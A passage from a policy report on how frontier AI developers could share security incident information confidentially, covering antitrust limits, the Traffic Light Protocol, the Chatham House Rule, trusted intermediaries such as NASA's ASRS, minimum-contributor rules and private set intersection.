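Here r is how strongly a company's sales fall when it raises its price, and m is how strongly they rise when its competitor raises its price. With r = 1, m = 0.5, d = 0.8, t = 1, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = α₃ = 0.25, each company shares about 13% of its information. If the products are closer substitutes, with m = 0.9, each shares about 25% for the same spending on security. Doubling the leakage costs halves the percentage shared.

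The model predicts more sharing in more competitive industries, contrary to what one might expect. It also predicts that larger companies share more, and that companies left to themselves share less than would be best for society. The first two predictions sound encouraging for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large and sell similar products.

The prediction depends on d, however. If d is zero or negative, s is zero and there is no sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind companies such as Symantec, which sell security products to large corporations and belong to an ISAC that their customers may know about. The Forum's exchange is confidential, and presumably few people choose a chatbot because its developer takes part. If customers do not reward sharing, then under the model the members have no reason to share.

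The model has other limits. Its result that companies share some information but not all is largely assumed, since Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the gains outweigh the leakage costs when nobody shares and that the reverse is true when everybody shares everything. They also assume that companies tell the truth. The model does not include a risk of identification that redaction could reduce, and with only two companies, neither could be anonymous to the other anyway. Gal-Or and Ghose did not test the model on data, and they call for empirical studies of real sharing organisations.

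### OpenAI's intrusion in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a meeting that April, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024, citing two unnamed people.

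According to those two people, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so not a threat to national security. Neither reason concerns the company's reputation or its rivals. The case therefore shows that a developer could lose technical secrets and feel free to say nothing, but it doesn't prove that the fear of being identified kept OpenAI quiet. OpenAI could not have used the Forum, which did not yet exist.

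By the time the intrusion became public, the story also involved the dismissal of an OpenAI manager. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner had written to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. Fortune (2024) reported the intrusion in the same article as an unrelated weakness in an OpenAI app. Had OpenAI announced the intrusion in April 2023, there would have been no dismissal to report with it. In the calculation above, this kind of extra loss is set at 50, although nobody knows its actual size.

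OpenAI could have warned other developers without revealing much. A warning such as "Attackers are going after the forums where researchers discuss their designs" would have been useful to any company whose researchers talk to each other online, and it could have come from any of them. But OpenAI would have had to leave out how the hacker got in, which is what the other developers would have most wanted to know.

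### Why copying is easier to discuss

Developers have been much more open about adversarial distillation, the copying of a model by training on its outputs. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about it. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the three companies announced the exchange, but Bloomberg attributed its report to people familiar with the matter.

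OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly identified themselves as victims of model copying. OpenAI warned Congress in February 2026 about the methods of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as culprits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

Shame probably explains part of the contrast with 2023. A stolen password makes a company look careless. Having its model copied is less embarrassing, because it suggests the model is worth copying and because copiers can use the same interface as paying customers, without breaking into anything.

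But there are other explanations. Because all three companies are known victims, a report of one more attempt reveals little about any of them. The benefit of sharing is also larger. US officials estimate that the copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, and each company sees only part of the evidence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* mentions account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts as data worth comparing. An account that one company has blocked may help another find ten more. The culprits are also foreign competitors, and the US government wants the companies to work together against them.

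Under the rule, b is high and L is close to zero, so the size of p hardly matters. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of this is due to shame. A fairer test would be a case of copying that exposed a developer's mistake. A developer that had overlooked thousands of fraudulent accounts for six months might readily share the list of accounts but still not want to admit how long it had taken to notice them.

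### The limits that antitrust law sets

The Forum says antitrust law has made its members cautious even in their exchange on distillation. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange of threat data would normally fall under the rule of reason, but an agreement among developers to delay their models could look like one to restrict output, which courts treat much more harshly.

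In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce these laws, issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They had heard that lawyers were advising companies against sharing, and they wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that companies almost always share threat data to protect their networks, that the data is usually very technical, and that it is unlikely to help anyone raise prices or reduce output. A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014), welcomed the statement as the clarity that critical infrastructure industries needed.

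Most of B's report would fit the agencies' definition of cyber threat information, which includes incident reports. The server's address and the file's hash match the agencies' examples. But the agencies contrast such data with prices, output and business plans, and they call the analysis "intensely fact-driven". At that time the Department of Justice had reviewed only one arrangement for sharing cybersecurity information, a proposal from the electricity industry in 2000, which it approved partly because participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future products, or recommend particular vendors.

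B's report comes close to some of these subjects. It names the maker of the flawed chips, and a fuller account might describe an unreleased model. Members who read it and agreed to stop buying Brand X chips until the maker had fixed the flaw would be agreeing on purchasing. In 1998, when companies were sharing ways to prepare their computers for the year 2000, the department warned them not to use the sharing as cover for agreements to avoid certain suppliers. The chip maker's name and any description of the model also help to identify B, so removing them would reduce both risks.

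The statement's more basic weakness is that it describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Just Security points out that it cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress added an antitrust exemption for cyber threat data in 2015, but according to Just Security, that exemption does not cover the newer risks from AI models.

The main argument that antitrust fears are holding developers back comes from Just Security, which reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often give their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. Formal advice from antitrust agencies often takes months, which is too slow for a warning about an attack. Felstead adds that uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that would survive a court challenge. He suggests this uncertainty may explain why OpenAI and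 Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models in a joint exercise in 2025.

This evidence comes largely from people with an interest in the answer. Meserole speaks for an organisation that the developers fund, and employees may find it easier to blame lawyers than to admit that they distrust a rival. Just Security's contributors helped to develop a bill on the subject, though they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law is a plausible reason for not planning joint measures against distillation, but a much weaker one for not reporting a stolen password, which is the kind of case the agencies had in mind in 2014. The Forum's members also settled the legal terms of their agreement within a year.

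The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, was introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would protect information sharing about risks including the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when this seriously threatens national security. A company relying on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address the listed risks. That might be difficult early in an investigation, when the victim often doesn't know who the attackers are. OpenAI believed that the person who hacked it in 2023 was a private individual, so a report of that intrusion might not have qualified in this category.

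The agencies' 2014 statement relies heavily on general guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. It also cites their policy statements on health care, and American Action Forum notes that the agencies have withdrawn statements of that kind too. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement for the guidelines. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, does not mention the 2014 statement, so the statement seems to remain in force even though it relies on withdrawn guidelines.

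Several groups used the consultation to ask for clarity about AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the International Center for Law & Economics cited the distillation exchange as an example of the problem. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had apparently issued nothing on AI by 17 November. On that date, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI companies, but many of them said guidance would be useful.

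Those experts were answering a question about agreements to slow the release of new models, and the dispute over such agreements has made the narrower question of threat data harder to settle. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. In September 2026 a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit is not about threat data, but it gives lawyers at these companies a good reason to ask who else will be on a call before they let a security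 engineer warn a competitor.

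## The Traffic Light Protocol and other handling rules

In the last set of figures, B's report was worth sending only when stricter confidentiality made the report less likely to reach customers, investors and people who might sue. Security teams usually ask for confidentiality with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. TLP has no rule about names, so some groups add one.

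### Origins

A British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, developed TLP in the early 2000s for exchanging sensitive information with companies, according to Luiijf and Kernkamp (2015) in *Sharing Cyber Security Information*. They call its key principle "originator control", meaning that whoever contributes the information decides how widely it can circulate. Recipients can see from the label's colour whether they may tell a colleague, so they no longer have to ask each time.

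The early rules suited closed meetings. Stikvoort's *ISTLP* (2009), which adapted the rules for a network of incident response teams, required guests to leave the room before anyone discussed RED information. FIRST, an international association of such teams, published a standard version in August 2016 and version 2.0 in August 2022. Version 2.0 renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

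### The labels in version 2.0

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one of which comes in two strengths:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. They may not tell anyone else, even at their own company. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients tell members of their own organization who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them tell their organization's clients, if the clients need the information to protect themselves or prevent further harm.
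- TLP:GREEN lets them tell anyone in their community, but not through channels that the public can read.
- TLP:CLEAR lets them tell anyone.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a community is a group with "common goals, practices, and informal trust relationships", and it can be as large as all the security practitioners in a country. If the source does not define the community, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cybersecurity. An organization is a group whose members have formally joined and follow common policies. Clients are people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from an organization.

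Information shared aloud needs a label too. CISA advises people in a discussion to assume that unlabeled information is CLEAR. If an engineer at B mentions the intrusion on a call and forgets to say "amber", listeners who follow that advice may share it with anyone. REN-ISAC (2023), the exchange for universities and research institutions, has a safer default and treats almost everything its members share as AMBER unless they say otherwise.

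### One report under each label

Suppose B sends its full account to one security engineer at each of the other five companies. All five can still work out that B is the victim, and the label determines who else they may tell.

| Label | Who may learn of the intrusion | What the recipients can do |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Five engineers | Very little, since they can't ask colleagues to fix the flaw or search the logs |
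| AMBER+STRICT | Staff at the five companies who need to know | Fix the flaw, search the logs, warn their own engineers |
| AMBER | Also the five companies' clients who need to know | Also help clients to protect themselves |
| GREEN | Potentially anyone who works in cybersecurity | Also ask outside specialists for help |
| CLEAR | Everyone, including the attackers | Anything, including publishing the report |

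RED protects B best but is the least useful label for the others. Luiijf and Kernkamp see this as the main challenge for people who share RED information, and say they have to consider what they could also supply as AMBER. In REN-ISAC's example, a member sends a sensitive message, colleagues ask to pass parts of it on, and the member resends it with the indicators marked AMBER and the rest marked RED. B could do the same by using a RED call to describe the two weekends of copying and sending the indicators and a description of the chip flaw as AMBER+STRICT.

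AMBER+STRICT seems the best label for most of B's report. According to CISA, recipients may use information with this label to protect outsiders as long as they don't share the information itself. E could therefore block the attackers' server for every customer in its data centres without telling any of them why. CISA also reads the label narrowly inside large corporations, so an engineer at Google would need B's permission before passing the report to another company owned by Alphabet.

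CISA's guide allows people who have received the same information to discuss it with each other, whatever its label. Even if the report is RED, D can therefore ask F whether F was the victim, and use the answer to narrow the possible victims in a partly redacted version down to B.

### Clients and organizations

Plain AMBER is risky in this group because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud computing and security services. It lets them tell cloud customers about the intrusion if those customers also receive security services, which makes them clients, and need to know. A flaw in the software that manages Brand X chips matters to every client that stores a model on them, so the companies could tell all of those clients.

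Suppose E has 1,000 such clients, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking what it hears. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 50 clients it would be about 5%. The news might do harm even without leaking, because some of E's clients probably also buy from B and may remember the day in March when B's coding assistant stopped working for six hours.

CISA tries to limit this by telling recipients to relabel AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT before they give it to a client. Otherwise the client could tell its own clients, who could tell theirs, and AMBER would in effect become GREEN. FIRST's standard does not include this instruction, so a member that follows only the standard might leave the label unchanged.

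The breadth of the word "organization" causes a different problem. FIRST allows it to be "as broad as all members of an information sharing organization". The Frontier Model Forum's six companies are formal members and have signed a common agreement, so they arguably fit the definition. This matters only if B has not sent everyone the same report. If B sends the full account only to D, which uses the same chips, and a redacted version to the rest, D could honestly believe that its "own organization" is the whole Forum and forward the full account to A, C, E and F.

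REN-ISAC reads plain AMBER in roughly this way. Its policy lets AMBER information go to all of REN-ISAC and its members' clients by default, and uses AMBER+STRICT to confine information to one member. By contrast, CISA's guide bars an ordinary member of a sharing group from passing AMBER information to the other members, although the group's managers may do so if the source sent it to the group. Under AMBER+STRICT, even the managers need the source's permission.

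Other exchanges have changed AMBER to suit their industries. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, written for financial companies, bars members from sharing AMBER information with clients but lets them share it with service providers that have a contractual duty of confidentiality. Under CISA's rules, which are nearly the reverse, a company needs permission before giving AMBER information to its outside security firm. RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, for retail and hospitality companies, replaces clients with "business partners", which could include almost anyone a retailer deals with.

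FIRST lets a source add restrictions that recipients must follow, so B can avoid most of this confusion by writing under the label: "For D's own security staff only. Do not share with other Forum members or with customers."

### When confidentiality is enough

All these labels take effect after the first recipients have read the report. They keep the report confidential but don't hide B's identity from those recipients, who work for its competitors. That is why confidentiality alone was not enough in the earlier calculation, where almost all of the remaining expected loss came from rivals.

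But the $15 million that rivals could cost B was an invented figure, and it could be lower because the other members also have to worry about intrusions, they already know roughly how B builds its systems, and their agreement limits what they may use a report for. If rivals could cost B only $3 million, sending the full account would create an expected loss from them of 0.90 × $3 million = $2.7 million. Customers, investors and lawsuits would add $0.85 million under stricter confidentiality, for a total of $3.55 million. That is less than the benefit of $5 million, so B should send the full account.

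Without the stricter confidentiality, the total would be 6.95 and B should stay silent. The label changes B's decision and, unlike redaction, leaves in the details that D, E and F need to fix their chips. With the other figures unchanged, confidentiality alone is enough to justify sharing as long as rivals could cost B less than about $4.6 million.

So a developer that mainly fears press coverage may not need anonymity from the other members. But the label makes a leak less likely only if those members obey it.

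### Rules about names

The best-known rule about names comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. People at a meeting under the Chatham House Rule may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Unlike TLP, the rule does not restrict where the information goes. FIRST's standard describes the two as distinct and allows groups to combine them.

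Luiijf and Kernkamp recommend the rule for protecting the anonymity of people who share information orally. In this report's terms, the rule provides non-attribution rather than anonymity, since everyone in the room knows who spoke. It protects only the people who took part, so if E describes the intrusion at B on a call that B missed, the wording of the rule does not cover B.

CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, has made the Chatham House Rule into a tag for written reports. A source that marks a report "TLP:AMBER TLP:EX:CHR" limits who may see it and bars recipients from disclosing where the information came from. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* gives the example of someone who reports a security flaw but does not want to be known as the person who found it. FIRST recognises only the labels in its own standard, which do not include CIRCL's tag, so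 B would have to explain the tag to recipients elsewhere.

Removing a name from the text of a message may not be enough, because the name can remain in the metadata. REN-ISAC tells members to paraphrase emails from its lists rather than forward them, since the headers may reveal the list or the sender.

FIRST has also designed the Information Exchange Policy, a more detailed set of instructions that software can read. Version 1.0, set out in FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy framework* (2017), has separate fields for the source and the victim. One specifies whether recipients may, must or must not name the source when they pass the information on. The other specifies whether they must obscure details that could identify the affected parties, for example by removing internet addresses, or by deleting a company's name but keeping its industry. The framework's sample policy for a mailing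 list combines AMBER with a ban on naming the source and a requirement to obscure the victims' identities.

The field for obscuring victims was still in a draft of version 2.0, FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 JSON Specification* (2017), but it is not in the final text, MacDonald and McKitrick's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 JSON Specification* (2019). The final text's 13 compulsory fields include one about naming the source but none about hiding the victim's identity. If E reports the intrusion at B under version 2.0, E can forbid recipients to name it as the source, but it has no standard way to protect B's identity.

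B could mark its own report like this:

| Field | Setting | What it means for a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| TLP | Amber | Limited disclosure |
| Affected party notifications | Must not | With amber, keeps the report inside the recipient's own organisation |
| Provider attribution | Must not | May not name B as the source when passing the report on |
| Permitted actions | Internally visible actions | May search its own logs, but may not do anything outsiders could notice |
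| Obfuscate affected parties (version 1.0 only) | Must | Has to remove details that point to B before passing the report on |

The first two settings together have much the same effect as AMBER+STRICT, which did not exist in 2019. The fourth would allow D to fix its chips quietly, but not to take a service offline while it did so.

Both identity fields apply only when a recipient passes the report on, so A still reads the original in full. MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo (2019) also warn in *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* that even when recipients are banned from naming the source, readers may still be able to work out who it is from the information itself. Another setting requires recipients to contact the source before they act. The paper's example is a report from which recipients could identify victims that the source had redacted. But recipients can contact B only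 if they know that B sent the report, or if someone relays their messages.

A ban on naming B restricts what A may say, but it doesn't stop A from working out B's identity by elimination. A can then call B's engineers with job offers without breaking the ban. If D gives a client a version that omits B's name but includes the date of the outage, the client can identify B by looking up the date. An employee of A might even think the ban doesn't apply to him because he worked out the name himself.

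B could close some of these gaps with a broader rule: "Do not discuss, inside or outside the Forum, which company this report concerns." That would cover guesses as well as facts. It would also forbid D's question to F and the round of denials that can expose a victim.

### Breaches and penalties

CISA's guide states that TLP is not legally binding. TLP also doesn't override laws, including freedom-of-information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* commits US agencies to follow the labels on information that companies share voluntarily, unless doing so conflicts with law or policy. If somebody requests B's report from an agency, the agency can't refuse solely because of the label, although a statutory exemption may apply.

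A subpoena raises a similar problem for the companies. Someone suing A over an intrusion into A's systems might demand every warning A had received, including B's. REN-ISAC's *Information Sharing Policy* (2018) required a member in this position to notify the exchange's directors before responding, discuss whether it could contest or narrow the request, and disclose only what the law required. This gives the exchange a chance to object, though the report may still be disclosed.

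The Chatham House Rule also has little formal enforcement. Chatham House can discipline its own members for breaking the rule, but in organisations without sanctions it works only if people regard it as morally binding (Chatham House, 2009).

One well-documented breach of TLP shows how these rules can fail. In the summer of 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sent energy and manufacturing companies a report marked AMBER about hackers who were targeting them. The New York Times obtained it and published a story on 6 July. In *DHS & FBI warn of attacks against US energy & manufacturing companies*, the security firm InGuardians blamed "an irresponsible organization" for giving the report to the press. It did not name the organisation or mention any penalty.

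The newspaper also misunderstood the label, which was meant to limit who saw the report. The excerpt in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Hackers Targeting Nuclear Facilities, Homeland Security and F.B.I. Say* (2017) describes amber as "the second-highest rating for the sensitivity of the threat", which made the report sound more alarming.

The Department of Homeland Security then had to reassure the public. Its statement did not identify the facilities, PBS reported, but administration officials told ABC News that the targets included the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. Wolf Creek declined to discuss security and stressed that the plant's operations were unaffected. The leak of the report had led to questions about a particular company within days.

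A leak from the Forum would be easier to trace, because the small membership that makes a victim easy to identify also makes a leaker easy to identify. The government's warning went to companies across two industries, any of which could have passed it on, whereas B would have only five companies to suspect. B could also word each copy slightly differently, so that a quoted passage would show whose copy the journalist had seen, though this would fail if the leaker paraphrased the report.

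Identifying a leaker is useful only if a penalty follows. REN-ISAC's penalties for breaking its policy range from counselling and a reprimand to loss of membership. Expulsion is a serious threat to a university, because it relies on the exchange, which has hundreds of other members. Expelling one of the six companies that pay for the Forum and sit on its board would be much harder, because the other five would lose all of that company's threat data.

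Contracts can make the rules enforceable. FS-ISAC includes its version of TLP in its operating rules, and CISA suggests a formal agreement where the standard labels do not fit. An agreement among the six companies could define "organization" as a single company, make AMBER+STRICT the default, require notice of a subpoena and specify a payment for each breach. The Forum's agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it does any of this.

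Even a well-drafted contract can be hard to enforce, because to sue A for revealing that B was the victim, B would normally have to identify itself as the victim in a public court. If the leak had reached only a few customers, the rest would learn of it from the lawsuit. Private arbitration would avoid this, and a fixed payment for a breach would mean B didn't have to prove how many customers it had lost. B would still have to show that the leak came from A, and A could reply that anyone who noticed the outage on 14 March might have guessed that B was the victim.

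## Trusted intermediaries

A label or contract protects B only after competitors have read its report. An intermediary is a non-government body that receives the report first, removes B's identity and passes the rest on. B then has to trust one organisation, instead of five rivals, with its name.

The intermediary's staff know that B sent the report, but the other members see only the version the staff release. B does not find out which member asks for more information, since a question can reveal as much as a report. If D asks which version of the Brand X software has the flaw, D is probably running that software and may be worried about its own machines.

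### From report to warning

Suppose B sends its full account of the stolen password to an intermediary with a few security specialists. They first check that B sent it, perhaps by calling a contact whose number they already have. To check the contents, they then run the malicious file on an isolated machine and ask B for the log entries that show the copying. The other members will rely on these checks because they can't judge an anonymous report by its sender's record. Without the checks, a member could invent a flaw in a rival's chips at no risk to its reputation.

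The specialists then redact the report. They can keep a table of every member's chips, data centres and products, and use it to count how many possible sources each version of the report leaves for each reader. B can't do this as well, because it may not even know that D uses Brand X. But B knows better which details are peculiar to B, such as the name of an internal project, so it should see the redacted version before anyone else.

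Next they compare the report with others. If D has already reported the same server, they can warn of an attack on two members and combine what the two know. B and D could not have made that connection themselves without revealing who they were.

The specialists also choose whom to warn. They could tell the maker of Brand X about the flaw and let it send a fix to all its customers. If 1,000 companies use the chips, the fix does not reveal which one was attacked. But D, E and F would not learn that attackers had used the flaw to reach a model's weights, so they might install the fix when convenient rather than that night.

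Finally, the intermediary passes questions to B and brings back B's answers. Each answer is a new identifying detail, so the specialists have to count again how many developers could be the victim before they pass it on. If only B and D run version 7 of the chip software, D can infer from the answer "version 7" that the victim was B.

An intermediary therefore hides the sender but leaves the difficulty with the contents where it was.

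### Anonymous submissions in an ISAC

REN-ISAC, the exchange for universities and research institutions, handles anonymous submissions mainly through its automated feed of indicators. By default, nobody may pass AMBER data from the feed to outside organisations. A member can permit this by marking the data, and some versions of the software have a button labelled "Submit anonymously to trusted partners", which are organisations that have a data-sharing agreement with REN-ISAC. Members who pass indicators from the feed to colleagues must remove information about the indicators' source.

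The button hides a university's identity from the partners, but the policy does not promise that it also hides it from other members. The ordinary email lists do not hide the sender. In one of the policy's examples, Cara Nguyen at State College emails a list about an attack she is investigating, and everyone on the list can see who she is. A member can ask recipients not to name it. Recipients also need an institution's permission to pass on AMBER information that identifies it, unless the name is already public or somebody needs it to respond to the attack.

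These rules suit a large exchange whose members mostly trust each other and worry about outsiders, but B most wants to hide from the other members. The button also covers only indicators, so B could not use it to send a full account.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to tell other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

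The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to act as a third party, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA is a government agency, so ASRS is not an intermediary in this report's sense, but its staff do the same work and have described it in unusual detail.

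A pilot who reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fills in a form with a strip at the top for a name, address and telephone numbers. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they may send an alert, without identities, to an organisation that can fix it. They group reports of the same event, and may telephone the pilot to clear up a detail. When they have finished, they return the strip to the pilot as proof of having reported, and destroy the original. After that NASA can't ask the pilot anything else, but it also no longer holds a name that could leak.

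The FAA says it may not seek information that might identify anyone involved, and that NASA may not give it such information. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a lack of competence.

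By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. The total had passed 2.3 million reports by April 2026, when NASA published *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, and NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. People evidently trust the system enough to use it, though one can't tell from the reports whether they do so for the anonymity or the waiver.

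Readers could identify the airline in some reports even without its name. Hooey describes the analysts removing the names of companies as well as people. They do this by hand, judging each detail in context, and make some dates and times less exact. According to the FAA, the public database also left out the aircraft's make and model until 1995. This omission is much like deleting "Brand X chips" from B's report, and it presumably caused a similar problem for anyone studying faults in a particular aircraft.

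Alerts have to be more specific. Los Angeles airport received one about confusing taxiway markings and agreed to repaint them. Naming the airport did not identify the pilot, because so many pilots use it. Another alert concerned ramp procedures at Charlotte airport. The airport already knew about the event, and its review found that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. Although the alert did not name anyone, the airport could connect it to a particular event and mistake.

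In a summary written after about 1.4 million reports, NASA stated that ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity. That record is impressive, but it covers only disclosures by NASA, and a well-informed reader could still have worked out who had filed a report.

Identifying the source of a report is much harder in aviation because there are so many reports. Someone who knows only that a report is among the 106,087 that ASRS received in 2023 starts with 16.7 bits of uncertainty about which one it is, whereas a Forum member trying to identify a victim has at most five candidates, or 2.32 bits. The volume also makes false reports less dangerous. NASA does not verify most of what it receives, and only about 7% reaches the online database, according to AOPA. One false report among 10,000 does little damage, but if six developers share reports, a single false one in a year could lead five security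 teams to search for a flaw that does not exist.

The waiver is also hard to copy. Pilots mainly fear the FAA, which can promise not to act, but nobody can make that promise in advance for the customers, investors and rivals that B mainly fears.

### Pooled airline data

A second aviation system collects data from companies rather than individuals, so it is closer to what the Forum would need. The FAA started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 and chose MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, to hold the airlines' data. More than 40 airlines have contributed recordings from their aircraft and reports from their employees, which together can show, for instance, how often crews approach a certain runway too fast.

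Airlines contribute data on the understanding that participants will use it only for safety. Federal rules also bar the FAA from using the flight recordings for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. MITRE removes identities and combines the data. An airline can then compare its rate of fast approaches with the rate for all participants, but it can't look up a competitor's rate.

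An average hides an airline's figure well if many other airlines contribute to it. But if one airline operates nearly all the flights at an airport, the airport's average is almost the same as that airline's own figure. To protect the airline, an analyst would have to combine several airports or withhold the average.

AI developers would find it difficult to divide the work as ASIAS and ASRS do. Airlines fly millions of similar flights, so combined figures can reveal a hazard that no single airline would have noticed. AI developers have few serious intrusions, and what others can learn from each one is usually in the details. Averaging B's intrusion with five members' uneventful months would remove the details the others need.

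### Minimum-contributor rules

Bodies that publish combined figures often require a minimum number of contributors, because members of a small group can subtract their own figures from the total to find another member's. If two hospitals of equal size learn that their nurses earn $40 an hour on average, the one that pays $38 knows that the other pays $42. With three hospitals, two can pool their figures and calculate the third's.

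US antitrust agencies once gave a well-known version of this rule. Their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) described a safety zone for surveys of prices and pay, within which the agencies would not normally challenge the participants. It had these conditions:

- A third party had to manage the survey. This could be a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association, among others.
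- The data had to be more than three months old.
- At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it, measured by weight.
- The results had to be combined enough that recipients could not identify any one provider's prices or pay.

The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission followed that July. The zone never covered threat data, and companies could lawfully share information outside it. The zone is still a useful test because it is precise and lawyers in many other industries adopted its numbers.

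The Forum would meet the first condition because it is a trade association, but B's report would fail the others. B shut the attackers out on 14 March, so under the three-month condition the warning could not go out until mid-June. Until then, the attackers could use the same flaw against D, E and F.

The number of contributors is an even bigger obstacle. B is the only contributor to the data on its intrusion, so it accounts for 100% of the figure. The intermediary could raise the number of contributors to six by asking every member how many intrusions it had and publishing the total, but if the other five report zero and the total is 1, B still accounts for all of it. For every member's share to be 25% or less, attackers must have broken into at least four members.

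Waiting for more victims would be a bad plan. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of suffering a certain kind of intrusion in a year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least five of the six suffer one is

6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.000055

or about 1 in 18,000. A minimum of two would be easier to reach, but in 76% of the years with any intrusion there would be only one victim. Real attackers often go after several similar companies, so these figures overstate the delay. The rule would still hold back a warning until the attackers had succeeded repeatedly, and it is most valuable before that.

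A minimum number of contributors makes sense for routine statistics, such as how many fraudulent emails all six members blocked in a quarter. For an intrusion, an intermediary could look for a second contributor instead of waiting for one. It could include the attackers' server in its next set of ordinary indicators and ask members to search their logs. If D finds a match within a day, the intermediary can write about two victims. If no member finds a match, B has to decide whether to accept a warning that may identify it.

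### Comparing lists without showing them

Cryptography can do some of the matching without anyone reading the members' data. With private set intersection, two companies find the entries that their lists have in common and learn nothing about the contents of the rest. Suppose B has a list of the attackers' addresses and D has a list of addresses that its machines have contacted. Their software turns each address x into a large number, h(x), by a procedure that both know. B raises its numbers to a secret power b, and D raises its numbers to a secret power d. They swap the results, and each applies its own power to what it has received. An address on both lists gives the same answer either way:

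(h(x)^b)^d = (h(x)^d)^b

The software does this arithmetic in a system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from a result to the secret power. D can therefore recognise the shared address but can't read the others on B's list. Ordinary hashes would not be enough, because the older, still common format for internet addresses allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. A could hash them all and look up every entry on B's list.

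This could help D discover an intrusion it had missed. It would not help E and F if the attackers had not yet reached them, because they would find no match and would learn nothing about the flaw in their chips. Like the minimum-contributor rule, private set intersection works only once there are two victims, or at least two targets.

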